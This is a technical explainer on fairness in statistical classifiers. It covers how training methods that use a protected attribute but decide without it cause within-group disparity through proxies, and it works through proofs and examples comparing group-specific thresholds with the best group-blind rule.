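# Unequal treatment within a group when a fairness-trained model sees a protected attribute only through proxies

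## What does it mean to use a protected attribute in training but not in decisions?

Many employers, lenders and universities choose among applicants with the help of a statistical model fitted to the records of earlier applicants. Suppose an employer wants a hiring model that does not take sex as an input but selects men and women at similar rates, even though the managers whose past decisions fill the records favoured men. Computer scientists have developed training methods that aim to meet both conditions. The learning algorithm uses each past applicant's sex while fitting the model, but the finished model makes its predictions without being given an applicant's sex. Critics object that such a model can still respond to sex through other details on the application that correlate with it, and that this disadvantages some women as well as some men.

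### Terms and measures

An applicant's *features*, x, include years of experience, degree and previous jobs. The *label*, y, is the outcome the model should predict, here 1 if the firm hired the person and 0 if it did not. The *protected attribute*, z, is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that decisions may not lawfully or fairly depend on. Here z is 1 for women and 0 for men. Most models first compute a *score*, a number that rises with the predicted chance that y is 1, and then accept everyone whose score reaches a *threshold*. A *group-aware rule* uses both x and z as inputs, while a *group-blind rule* uses only x.

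The employer's ban on sex as an input demands *treatment parity*, which means that the model does not take the protected attribute as an input. The demand for similar hiring rates is a demand for *impact parity*, which means that groups receive favourable decisions at equal or nearly equal rates. Exact equality is called demographic parity, which *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) defines as statistical independence between the model's output and the attribute. The terms treatment parity and impact parity echo "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" in US discrimination law, and legal caution is a common reason for hiding the attribute. But both are technical conditions that anyone can check, the first by reading the model's list of inputs and the second by counting its decisions for each group.

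*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a table of ten job applicants, in which four of the five men and two of the five women were hired. The *Calders-Verwer gap* is the difference between the two acceptance rates, 80% and 40%, so here it is 40 percentage points. The *p-% rule* uses the ratio instead, and requires the lower rate to be at least p per cent of the higher. Here the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 50%, so the outcome satisfies a 50-% rule and nothing stricter. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports a benchmark of 80%. To meet it, the women's rate would have to reach 64%, which would mean hiring four of the five women. A firm that hired 42% of men and 2% of women would have the same 40-point gap, but its ratio would be below 5%.

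### Why deleting the attribute does not equalise outcomes

The employer could simply delete the column for sex and train the model as usual. That secures treatment parity. What it does for impact parity depends on the remaining features, because a group-blind model gives the same decision d(x) to everyone with the same features. A group's acceptance rate is therefore

rate(z) = Σₓ d(x) · P(x | z),

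where P(x | z) is the share of group z that has features x. The decisions d(x) are identical for men and women, so the rates can differ only if men and women bring different features to the firm. Usually they do. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, fitted a model of reoffending to 5,278 records from Florida, using age, sex, type of charge, number of earlier offences and length of stay in custody. Race was not an input. The average score was still 0.543 for African Americans and 0.438 for white people.

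Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees with and without the protected attribute and compared the gaps between groups in the trees' predictions. On US census records, where the task was to predict a high income, the gap between men and women was 16.48 points with sex among the inputs and 16.65 points without it. On data about crime in American communities, removing the protected attribute narrowed the gap from 40.14 points to 38.07. Removal helped more on the 2001 Dutch census, where it roughly halved the gap, from 34.91 points to 17.92.

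The features that carry such a gap are *proxies*. A proxy is any feature that correlates with the protected attribute, whether or not it also predicts the outcome. Under this wide definition, years of experience is a proxy if men in the applicant pool have more of it, and so is a hobby that correlates with sex but has no bearing on the job. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on lending, discusses the US Federal Reserve's narrower definition, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link with the group. The distinction matters because removing the features that look suspicious still leaves the proxies that look legitimate. In a test on US census records, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that correcting every decision an audit had flagged as biased raised the impact ratio for sex from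 0.078 to 0.449. Education and working hours, which the audit classed as merit, kept the ratio well below 0.80.

The presence of a proxy also doesn't prove that a model uses it as one. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) imagine a bank serving four postal districts, two with mostly white and two with mostly black residents. If the bank lends only in the two mostly white districts, it reproduces a racial rule even though its data has no column for race. If it lends in one mostly white and one mostly black district, its decisions still depend on the postcode but are unrelated to race.

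How much the features together reveal about the protected attribute varies greatly. Under *full encoding* they determine it exactly, while under *partial encoding* they only make one group more or less likely. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained classifiers to predict the attribute from the other features in several standard data sets. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The score for race was 0.69 in criminal records and 0.68 in a set of employment data. For sex it was 0.93 in the US census records, which contain a field with the values "husband" and "wife", and 0.998 in chest X-rays. The X-rays come close to full encoding, while the other data sets encode the attribute only partially.

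### Training with the attribute, deciding without it

A *disparate learning process*, or DLP, is a training method that uses the protected attribute but outputs a model that does not take it as an input. Formally it is a map A from data to a model f:

A : {(x₁, y₁, z₁), …, (x_N, y_N, z_N)} ↦ f, with f : x ↦ {0, 1}.

The training data include the attribute z, but the model f takes only x as input. Deleting z before training also produces a function of x alone, so a disparate learning process (DLP) has no wider a choice of models than deletion does. But during training, a DLP can measure how each candidate model's decisions affect men and women, and reject candidates on that basis.

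This arrangement has other names. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) uses "attribute-blind" for the setting in which the attribute is available only during training. Divol and Gaucher use "unawareness framework", which is easily confused with "fairness through unawareness", the usual term for simply deleting the attribute.

The DLP of Zafar and colleagues starts from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If θ is the list of weights and x the list of an applicant's features, the applicant's score is θ·x, and the model accepts applicants who score zero or more. (A constant term among the features serves as a threshold.) The decision boundary is where the score is exactly zero. The sign of an applicant's score gives their side of the boundary, and its size reflects their distance from it.

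Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the model fits the recorded decisions. In logistic regression, the predicted probability of a hire is 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)), and the loss is minus the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the recorded decisions. If past managers favoured men, a model that fits their decisions well will tend to favour men too.

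The natural remedy would be to minimise the loss subject to a p-% rule, but that is hard to compute. The rule depends only on how many people lie on each side of the boundary, so a small change in the weights that carries nobody across leaves it exactly where it was, and the optimiser gets no hint of which way to go. The rule is also non-convex in the weights, which makes the best solution difficult to find efficiently. Zafar and colleagues replace it with a smoother quantity, the covariance between the protected attribute and the score:

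Cov = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) θ·xᵢ,

where z̄ is the share of women in the training data. The whole method is then to minimise L(θ) while holding Cov between −c and c, for some small number c that the user sets. Lowering c towards zero brings the hiring rates closer together in practice, at the price of a worse fit.

For an attribute with two values, the covariance equals z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between the women's average score and the men's, so the constraint pulls the two averages together. Sex enters only through the factors (zᵢ − z̄), which belong to people in the training data. After training, the firm keeps only the weights and scores a new applicant by computing θ·x, which has no term for z. The sex column therefore affects the new applicant's score only through its effect on the size of the weights.

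The score's covariance with sex is the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight times its own covariance with sex. Suppose experience has covariance −0.5 with being a woman, and a university course popular with women has covariance +0.25. A weight of 1 on experience then contributes −0.5. Training can bring the total to zero by removing experience from the model, by putting a weight of 2 on the course, or by some mixture of the two. Minimizing the loss selects the option that least worsens the fit to past decisions. The constraint is the same whether or not the course helps anyone do the job.

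Zafar and colleagues plotted the decision boundary for 4,000 artificial people with two features each. The boundary rotated as they lowered c, and it rotated further when they strengthened the link between the attribute and the label. Rotation changes the relative weight of the features and therefore who ranks above whom, whereas a shift in the boundary would only move the cut-off.

Covariance remains a stand-in for the hiring rates, and Zafar and colleagues report the connection between the two only as an observation in their data. The connection can fail. For example, if five men score 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4, and five women score 3, 3, −2, −2 and −2, both averages are zero and so is the covariance, yet the model accepts four men and two women, the same unequal outcome as in Kamiran and Calders's table. Two groups can also have the same share of people above the boundary but quite different averages,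 so equal acceptance rates do not always make the covariance approximately zero in a large sample, contrary to what Zafar and colleagues state. A careful user would train models at several values of c and count how many men and women each one accepts.

The same paper reverses the problem for firms that can accept only a small drop in accuracy. The user caps the training loss at a chosen multiple of its unconstrained minimum, and the optimiser makes the covariance as small as the cap allows. Another variant caps each person's loss separately, and can prevent the new model from rejecting chosen people in the training data whom the unconstrained model accepted.

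### The wider family and its critics

Several other methods use the attribute in training to produce a group-blind model. Rule filtering extracts if-then rules from past decisions and discards those with too unequal an effect. It builds on the idea of a discriminatory rule, which Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini introduced in *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008). A regulariser adds the measure of unfairness to the loss as a penalty instead of imposing a fixed limit, though an early version by Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues still used the attribute at decision time and so was not a DLP in the strict sense. Relabelling changes the data before training. In the table of ten applicants, Kamiran and Calders relabel the highest-scoring rejected woman as hired and the lowest-scoring hired man as rejected, which leaves three women and three men hired. They also propose a gentler method, reweighing,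 which keeps every label but counts each hired woman one and a half times and each hired man three-quarters of a time. Sharma's 2026 method also uses group membership to find proxies and learn a correction for them, but doesn't need it when the lender scores a borrower.

The name "disparate learning process" (DLP) comes from Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley (2018), who grouped these methods together to criticise them. They support their claims with mathematics and with experiments on hiring, admissions and credit data. One claim is that when other features correlate with the protected attribute, a DLP indirectly brings back the unequal treatment that hiding the attribute was supposed to prevent. Another is that when the features only partly reveal group membership, a DLP causes *intra-group disparity*, also called within-class discrimination, in which members of the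 same group are treated differently on the basis of features irrelevant to the outcome. Two women equally likely to do well in a job could then receive different decisions because one has a more typically female application.

Lipton and colleagues also argue that, for a given degree of impact parity, a DLP is generally less accurate than a group-aware rule with a separate score cutoff for each group. They conclude that an institution that wants impact parity should use the attribute openly.

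## What is the most accurate rule when the attribute may be used?

The argument for using the attribute openly rests on a proof by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (NeurIPS 2018). They prove that once an employer has settled what share of the men and what share of the women to accept, the most accurate rule ranks each group separately and takes the top of each list. Most of the reasoning comes from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, in which Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) worked it out for courts deciding which defendants to detain before trial.

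### Accuracy as a sum over accepted applicants

Let p be the probability that an applicant's label y is 1, given both the features x and the protected attribute z. Let d be 1 if a rule accepts the applicant and 0 if it rejects them. A decision is correct when d and y agree, so

accuracy = E[yd + (1 − y)(1 − d)] = 2E[yd] − E[d] + 1 − E[y],

where E is the average over all applicants. The decision depends only on x and z, so averaging over applicants who share the same x and z turns y into p:

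accuracy = 2E[d(p − 0.5)] + 1 − E[y].

The last two terms are the same for every rule. Maximising accuracy therefore means maximising E[d(p − 0.5)]. (Lemma 1 of the 2018 paper prints the constant as 1 + E[y], a slip of sign that does not affect the conclusion.)

Each accepted applicant adds p − 0.5 to the total, and each rejected applicant adds nothing. With no parity requirement, the best rule accepts everyone whose p is at least 0.5, men and women alike. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use a more general quantity called immediate utility, E[d(p − c)], where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that is subtracted for each acceptance. An employer who thinks a bad hire does more damage than missing a good one would set c above 0.5. The arguments below work the same way for any such c.

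### Closing the gap at the lowest cost

Suppose five men have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five women have probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. A single cutoff of 0.5 accepts four men and two women, which leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between their acceptance rates. The employer can expect 7.1 of the ten decisions to be correct.

To narrow the gap, the employer can accept a woman whom the cutoff rejected or reject a man whom it accepted. Either change closes 20 points. For a woman with probability p, rejection is right with probability 1 − p and acceptance with probability p, so accepting her lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 1 − 2p. Rejecting a man lowers it by 2p − 1. Accepting the woman at 0.45 gives the smallest loss, 0.1, and rejecting the man at 0.6 gives the next smallest, 0.2. With both changes, the employer hires three men and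 three women and can expect 6.8 correct decisions. Accepting the women at 0.45 and 0.35 would also have closed the gap, but with a loss of 0.4 instead of 0.3.

Accuracy always falls least when the rule accepts the highest-ranked woman still rejected and rejects the lowest-ranked man still accepted. The result is therefore a pair of *group-specific thresholds*, which in this example are 0.38 for women and 0.62 for men.

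When the groups differ in size, one decision moves the smaller group's acceptance rate further. If a quarter of the applicants are women, accepting one more woman narrows the gap as much as rejecting three men, so it is worth up to three times the loss of accuracy. The employer should keep flipping decisions until the next flip would cost the same per point of gap in both groups. If s_w and s_m are the shares of women and men among the applicants, that condition gives

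women's threshold = 1/2 − t/(2s_w), men's threshold = 1/2 + t/(2s_m),

where t is just large enough to bring the gap down to the permitted size. With women a quarter of the pool and t = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.30 for women and about 0.57 for men.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove a general version of this formula in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. They use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result that identifies the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms. Here accuracy takes the place of the test's power, and the permitted gap takes the place of the false-alarm rate. They also prove that the lowest achievable error rate is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further one-point reduction in the gap raises the error rate by at least as much as the one before. The flipping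 argument shows why, since the first candidates flipped are those who add the least error.

Lipton and colleagues turn the same idea into an algorithm for the p-% rule. Let r be the required ratio, such as 0.8 for the 80% benchmark, and let q_m and q_w be the acceptance rates of men and women. The rule holds when r·q_m − q_w is zero or less. Starting from the single cutoff of 0.5, the algorithm scores each possible flip by how much it reduces this quantity per unit of accuracy lost:

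- for a rejected woman, 1/(n_w(1 − 2p));
- for an accepted man, r/(n_m(2p − 1)),

where n_w and n_m are the numbers of women and men. It then flips decisions in descending order of score until the rule holds. No flip changes anyone else's score, so the employer only needs to sort the applicants once. Because of the factor r, rejecting a man does less to satisfy an 80% rule than to close the difference in rates, and the two requirements generally lead to different thresholds. In a small pool the last flip can overshoot. Three women and four men would give a ratio of only 75% in the ten-person example, so the 80% rule requires both flips and the result is exact equality.

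### Why a DLP with the same acceptance rates cannot do better

By Proposition 3 of the 2018 paper, the most accurate rule that keeps the Calders-Verwer gap within a given limit, or that satisfies a given p-% rule, accepts an applicant exactly when p ≥ t_z. The threshold t_z depends only on the applicant's group and the limit chosen. This is because, whatever shares of the men and of the women the best rule accepts, E[d(p − 0.5)] is largest for those shares when the rule accepts the people with the highest p in each group.

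Theorem 4 compares this rule, d*, with a DLP that accepts the same share of men and the same share of women. The DLP is never more accurate, and it is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions. The difference in accuracy is

2E[(d* − d_DLP)(p − 0.5)],

so only the applicants on whom the two rules disagree matter. Consider the women first. Both rules accept the same number of women, so for every woman whom only d* accepts there is another whom only the DLP accepts. The first woman's p is at or above the women's threshold and the second woman's is below it, so each such exchange makes the DLP less accurate. The same holds among the men, and adding up the exchanges gives the theorem. In the ten-person example, a DLP might also accept three men and three women, but choose the woman at 0.35 over the woman at 0.6 because her application looks more typically female. The expected number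 of correct decisions would then drop from 6.8 to 6.3.

Within each group, d* accepts the people with the highest p. This is not true across the two groups, since d* here accepts a woman with p = 0.45 and rejects a man with p = 0.6. The published proof pools the groups and applies the claim to everyone together, but its conclusion still holds because the exchanges balance within each group.

The proof does not depend on how the DLP was trained, so it also applies to a model that had the attribute deleted, or to any other rule with the same two acceptance rates. The best DLP for a given gap may accept different shares of men and women from the best threshold rule. Even then, the best group-aware rule for that gap is at least as accurate as the best group-blind one, because a group-aware employer can ignore z and use any group-blind rule. The theorem does not cover comparisons between rules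 with different gaps, such as a DLP that leaves a gap of 5 points and a threshold rule that leaves 10.

Little of this was new in 2018. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal under exact parity, including when the number of places is fixed. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) independently derived thresholds for approximate parity as a special case of a formula for rules that may not use the attribute. One NeurIPS referee of the 2018 paper wrote that its theoretical results "follow almost directly" from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, and considered the experiments its main contribution.

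### What thresholds offer and who pays

Lipton and colleagues claim three advantages for group-specific thresholds. The first is optimality, as just proved. The second is *within-group ordering*, which means that nobody is passed over for a member of the same group with a lower predicted outcome. This holds because each group has one cutoff. The third is that an institution can guarantee that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place they would have had under the single cutoff. The flipping procedure already guarantees this because its only effect on women is to accept more of them. Adding the guarantee as a formal constraint caps the women's threshold but doesn't change the form of the rule.

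The ordering holds only within each group, so it doesn't protect the man at 0.6, who loses his place while a woman at 0.45 gains one. An employer could avoid rejecting any men by accepting more women instead, but as the example showed, that lowers accuracy more and requires more places.

Even the most accurate way of reaching parity can substantially reduce accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the risk of violent reoffending for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and considered rules that would detain 30% of them. A single cutoff would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. With separate thresholds set to equalise these rates, 17% of those detained would be people released under the single cutoff. An equal number of higher-risk defendants would go free, and estimated violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%.

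### Two ways a DLP loses accuracy

A DLP can lose accuracy by predicting the label y less well or by closing the gap less efficiently. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) separates these two sources of loss by defining one quantity for the best available prediction of y and another for how much accepting a given applicant changes the gap. Each quantity has a group-aware and a group-blind version.

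Without z, the best prediction is the average of the men's and women's probabilities at the same x, weighted by how many men and women have those features. Suppose men with certain features have a p of 0.7, women with the same features have a p of 0.4, and there are equal numbers of each. With a cutoff of 0.5 for everyone, a group-blind model predicts 0.55 for all of them and accepts them all, while a group-aware model accepts only the men. Leaving out z can therefore reduce accuracy even without a parity requirement, though the loss can be negligible. Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of their risk model and found that adding it did not improve the model's ranking of defendants it had not been trained on.

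Even if sex adds nothing to the prediction of y, a group-blind rule still loses accuracy by closing the gap inefficiently. A group-aware employer can accept ten more women, but a group-blind rule has to accept everyone with a given set of features, so its ten extra people may be six women and four men. If the whole pool has equal numbers of men and women, accepting these ten narrows the gap by only a fifth as much as accepting ten women, for the same loss of accuracy.

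The inefficiency can become severe when the permitted gap is small. Hou and Zhang show this for equality of opportunity, a related criterion that compares acceptance rates only among people whose label is 1. As the permitted gap shrinks towards zero, the best group-aware rule loses accuracy at a bounded rate. For group-blind rules, the rate in some populations is of the order of one divided by the permitted gap.

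### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes that the employer knows p exactly, but another NeurIPS referee pointed out that real classifiers learn from data. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative data can make the gains hard to realise. With estimated probabilities, the thresholds select the people with the highest estimates, and a poorly fitted group-aware model can be less accurate than a well-fitted DLP. The thresholds also need to be estimated. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, do this using only people's predicted probabilities and group membership. Their bound on the bias of the estimated thresholds shrinks as the sample grows but is larger for smaller groups, so a minority's threshold is harder to estimate.

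There is some evidence that the advantage holds in practice. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of model evaluations on several tabular data sets. They found that no other method they could evaluate offered a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than taking the most accurate predictor and adjusting its decisions afterwards. But they equalised error rates, so the result supports thresholds for impact parity only indirectly.

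The proof also assumes that p varies continuously, so that no block of applicants shares the same value. Degrees and years of experience are discrete, so real applicants often tie. If parity requires accepting half of a tied block, no cutoff can do this, and Zeng and colleagues show that the best rule must then randomise. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider the assumption mild because slight smoothing removes the ties.

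A different definition of parity can change the best rule even more. Baumann (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied the requirement that accepted members of each group succeed at equal rates. Under this requirement, the best rule can set an upper limit for one group and select its least promising members. Lower cutoffs are optimal when acceptance rates must be equal, but not under every fairness criterion.

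The most serious limitation is that accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, which in the hiring example are decisions by managers who favoured men. The probability p is then the chance that those managers would have hired the applicant, and within-group ordering ranks women by that chance. If the managers marked every woman down by the same proportion, the order among women would still be right, and a lower threshold for women could correct for the bias. But if they marked mothers down more than other women, the order would be wrong, and a different threshold would not correct it.

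Biased labels also make a DLP's lower accuracy harder to interpret. If sex helps to predict the label only because managers discriminated, a model that cannot use sex when predicting is less able to reproduce their discrimination. It could match the recorded labels less often and yet be better at identifying who would do the job well. Lipton and colleagues recognise the problem of biased labels but leave it open.

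## What does the best rule look like when the attribute is hidden?

The most accurate group-blind rule varies its cutoff with an applicant's features other than sex. It cannot set separate cutoffs for men and women because sex is not among its inputs. Instead, it requires a higher predicted outcome from applicants whose features are typical of the group with the higher acceptance rate, and a lower one from applicants whose features are typical of the other group.

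*Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) proved this for exact demographic parity and any number of groups, and Divol and Gaucher gave a simpler form for two groups. Menon and Williamson had already characterised such rules for two groups but, as Zeng and colleagues point out, did not give an explicit form. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen and Divol and Gaucher both offer their results as a theoretical explanation of what Lipton and colleagues had seen in simulations.

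### Deriving the rule

Call the groups A and B, and let s_A and s_B be their shares of the applicants. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1 for an applicant with features x, which is the best prediction available without the attribute. A group-blind rule d(x) then has

accuracy = 2E[d(x)(η(x) − 0.5)] + 1 − E[y],

by the same algebra as for a group-aware rule. An employer who weighs the two kinds of mistake differently, or who has a fixed number of places, replaces 0.5 with some other cutoff c.

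The difference between the two acceptance rates is

rate(A) − rate(B) = Σₓ d(x)[P(x | A) − P(x | B)].

By Bayes' rule, P(x | A) equals P(A | x)P(x)/s_A, and the same holds for B. Substituting both gives

rate(A) − rate(B) = E[d(x)Δ(x)], where Δ(x) = P(A | x)/s_A − P(B | x)/s_B.

The quantity Δ(x) is the *group signal*, which measures how strongly a person's features suggest one group rather than the other. (Divol and Gaucher's version differs by a constant factor, which has no effect on the decisions.)

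Accepting someone with features x therefore adds η(x) − c to the employer's objective and Δ(x) to the gap. If each unit of gap carries a price κ, accepting the person is worthwhile when η(x) − c − κΔ(x) is at least zero. The best group-blind rule is thus to

accept when η(x) ≥ c + κΔ(x).

Divol and Gaucher write y for the cutoff c. The value of κ must be just large enough to close the gap. Raising κ makes acceptance harder for people with a positive signal and easier for people with a negative one. The gap can therefore only shrink as κ rises, so a simple search finds the right value.

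To see that no other group-blind rule does better, let d* be this rule and d′ any other group-blind rule that achieves parity. Both have E[dΔ] = 0, so

E[d′(η − c)] = E[d′(η − c − κΔ)] ≤ E[d*(η − c − κΔ)] = E[d*(η − c)].

The inequality holds because d* accepts everyone for whom η − c − κΔ is positive and nobody for whom it is negative.

The flipping procedure for group-aware rules gives the same rule. When the attribute is hidden, each changed decision reduces accuracy in proportion to |η(x) − c| and moves the gap in proportion to |Δ(x)|. The constant κ is the ratio of the two at the point where the gap closes.

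### What the group signal does

Because P(B | x) is 1 − P(A | x), the signal simplifies to

Δ(x) = (P(A | x) − s_A)/(s_A s_B).

The signal is positive when a person's features make them more likely to belong to A than a random applicant is, so it can be negative even for someone who probably belongs to A. Suppose B makes up a tenth of the applicants, and half of B but only a tenth of A went to a certain school. Someone from that school has a 64% chance of belonging to A. That is below A's 90% share of the pool, so the signal is negative and the person faces a lower cutoff. The signal averages zero over all applicants, so the average cutoff stays where it was before the parity requirement, as Gaucher and colleagues note.

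A feature that has no bearing on the outcome can still affect the decision, but only through what it signals about group membership. For example, two applicants who differ only in an irrelevant hobby that is more common in B have the same η(x) but different values of Δ(x). They therefore face different cutoffs, and one may get the job while the other does not.

A proxy that also predicts the outcome affects both the applicant's η(x) and the cutoff the applicant must meet. If experience predicts good work and is more common in A, an extra year raises both. The rule therefore gives experience less weight than its predictive value alone would justify.

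The best rule depends on the applicant only through η(x) and Δ(x). Divol and Gaucher prove that the same holds when the model predicts a quantity, such as a salary, and the predictions must have the same distribution in both groups.

Each applicant can be plotted as a point on a plane, with η(x) on the horizontal axis and Δ(x) on the vertical. A single cutoff at c is a vertical line. Requiring parity tilts that line around the point where η(x) = c and Δ(x) = 0, so applicants with no group signal keep their original decisions.

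Under full encoding, every member of A has P(A | x) = 1 and every member of B has P(A | x) = 0. All the points then lie on two horizontal lines, one at 1/s_A and the other at −1/s_B. The tilted line crosses each of them once, at

cutoff for A = c + κ/s_A, cutoff for B = c − κ/s_B.

These are the group-specific thresholds of the group-aware rule, with κ equal to half the earlier t. When the features determine the group, hiding the attribute does not change the best rule.

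Under partial encoding, an employer may have to work out the best group-blind rule again each time it changes how selective it is. The tilt depends on c, so the lines for two values of c can cross. Divol and Gaucher construct a population in which some people with high predictions and a strong signal are rejected at one value of c but accepted at a higher, stricter one. In such a population, no single ranking of applicants gives the best group-blind rule at every cutoff. Divol and Gaucher also prove that this cannot happen under full encoding.

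### A worked example with hair length

Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and there are 100 places in total. In A, the predicted outcome is 0.6 for 60 people and 0.4 for the other 40. In B, it is 0.6 for 40 people and 0.4 for the other 60. Hair length has no bearing on the outcome and is independent of the predicted outcome within each group, but 80% of B and 20% of A have long hair.

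With no parity requirement, the employer accepts everyone who scores 0.6, which means 60 members of A and 40 of B. Each of the 200 decisions is correct with probability 0.6, so the employer can expect 120 to be correct.

An employer who may use the attribute can reach parity by rejecting ten of the 0.6 scorers in A and accepting ten of the 0.4 scorers in B. Each of these 20 changed decisions is correct with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, so the expected number of correct decisions falls by 20 × 0.2 = 4.

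An employer who sees only score and hair length can distinguish four kinds of applicant. Here c is 0.5 and κ works out to 0.07.

| Score | Hair | Members of A | Members of B | Group signal Δ(x) | Cutoff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | long | 12 | 32 | −0.91 | 0.44 | accept all |
| 0.6 | short | 48 | 8 | +1.43 | 0.60 | accept three quarters |
| 0.4 | long | 8 | 48 | −1.43 | 0.40 | accept a quarter |
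| 0.4 | short | 32 | 12 | +0.91 | 0.56 | reject all |

The short-haired 0.6 scorers and the long-haired 0.4 scorers are exactly at their cutoffs, so the employer chooses among them by lottery. It rejects 14 of the 56 short-haired 0.6 scorers, on average 12 from A and two from B. It accepts 14 of the 56 long-haired 0.4 scorers, on average two from A and 12 from B. Each group ends up with 50 places.

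This changes 28 decisions and reduces the expected number of correct ones by 5.6. The employer needs more changes than before because hair length is an imperfect guide to group. Of every seven short-haired applicants who score 0.6 and are rejected, six belong to A and one to B, so seven rejections narrow the gap by only five percentage points, instead of the seven points if all were from A.

Two members of B who scored 0.6 lose places they would have kept under either the single cutoff or group-specific thresholds, while 12 members of B who scored 0.4 gain places because they have long hair. Within A, two long-haired people who scored 0.4 get in while 12 short-haired people who scored 0.6 are turned away. This intra-group disparity accounts for all of the extra loss. Compared with group-specific thresholds, the blind rule replaces two people who scored 0.6 with two who scored 0.4 in each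 group. Each replacement adds 0.4 to the loss, for a total of 1.6. Divol and Gaucher prove that such reversals are the usual result under partial encoding.

A construction by Gaucher and colleagues shows where the two unlucky members of B come from. They prove that, with two groups, the best group-blind rule is a group-aware rule for an artificial population, which is made by cancelling members of A against members of B who have the same features. Among the short-haired applicants who score 0.6, 48 are in A and eight are in B, so 40 from A remain. Cancelling the other three kinds of applicant in the same way gives a total of 60 people from A, all with short hair, and 60 from B, all with long hair.

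In this smaller population, hair reveals the group perfectly. Two thirds of the remaining members of A score 0.6, but only one third of the remaining members of B do. To bring both acceptance rates to one half, the employer rejects a quarter of the short-haired 0.6 scorers and accepts a quarter of the long-haired 0.4 scorers. But a group-blind rule has to apply the same fractions to everyone with those features, including the people who cancelled out. That is how two short-haired members of B lose their places. (When signals vary in strength, the construction also divides each person's distance from the cutoff by the size of the signal.)

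Gaucher and colleagues warn that guessing each applicant's group from the features and then applying the ordinary group-specific thresholds does not achieve parity in general. In the example, the best guess is that short-haired people belong to A and long-haired people to B. With known groups, the employer rejected a sixth of A's 0.6 scorers and accepted a sixth of B's 0.4 scorers. Applying those fractions to the guessed groups gives A about 53 places and B about 47, because some of the guesses are wrong. To make up for the errors, the employer has to raise both fractions to a quarter.

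The lottery is needed because so many applicants tie. Divol and Gaucher assume that such ties do not occur, whereas Hou and Zhang allow the rule to randomise among people exactly on their cutoffs. Without a lottery, this employer would have to accept or reject each block of tied applicants as a whole, and no combination of blocks that fills exactly 100 places gives each group 50. With finely graded scores, the cutoffs would fall between individuals, but high scorers who look like members of A would still be at risk, whichever group they belong to.

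### How the harm depends on the strength of the proxy

In the example, hair length matched the group (long in B, short in A) for 80% of people. The next table repeats the calculation for other percentages, keeping 100 places and exact parity. The second column gives the fraction of short-haired people scoring 0.6 whom the employer rejects, which is also the fraction of long-haired people scoring 0.4 whom it accepts.

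| Hair matches group | Fraction changed | κ | Decisions changed | Expected correct decisions lost | 0.6 scorers in B who lose places | 0.4 scorers in A who gain places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/6 | 0.05 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1/4 | 0.07 | 28 | 5.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 1/2 | 0.13 | 52 | 10.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 50% | all | 0.25 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a fraction q of people have hair that matches their group, where q is at least one half. The employer then changes 20(2 + q)/(5q − 2) decisions, and 20(1 − q)/(5q − 2) qualified members of B lose their places. When q is 90%, fewer than one qualified member of B loses a place on average.

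The harm therefore falls as the proxy encodes the attribute more completely. The employer aims for the same parity in every row, but a weak proxy forces it to change many more decisions to get there. For every member of A it rejects, it also rejects more members of B by mistake than it would with a strong proxy. This may be surprising, because a strong proxy looks more like a breach of the ban on using the attribute.

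The fall in accuracy loss does not depend on the scores in the example. An employer with an 80% proxy could misread the hair of one person in three, chosen at random, and would then have a 60% proxy. Because it could always discard information this way, the best rule with the stronger proxy must be at least as accurate as the best rule with the weaker one. The number of qualified people harmed also falls in the example, but this argument does not prove that it falls in every population.

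In the last row, hair length is no longer a proxy. The only remaining clue to group membership is the score, since 60% of the people who score 0.6 belong to A. The rule raises the cutoff for high scorers until everyone's score equals their own cutoff, so the score no longer affects who is accepted. The employer would do just as well to pick 100 people at random, and can expect only 100 of its 200 decisions to be correct. Accepting everyone with long hair would give the same acceptance rates and accuracy.

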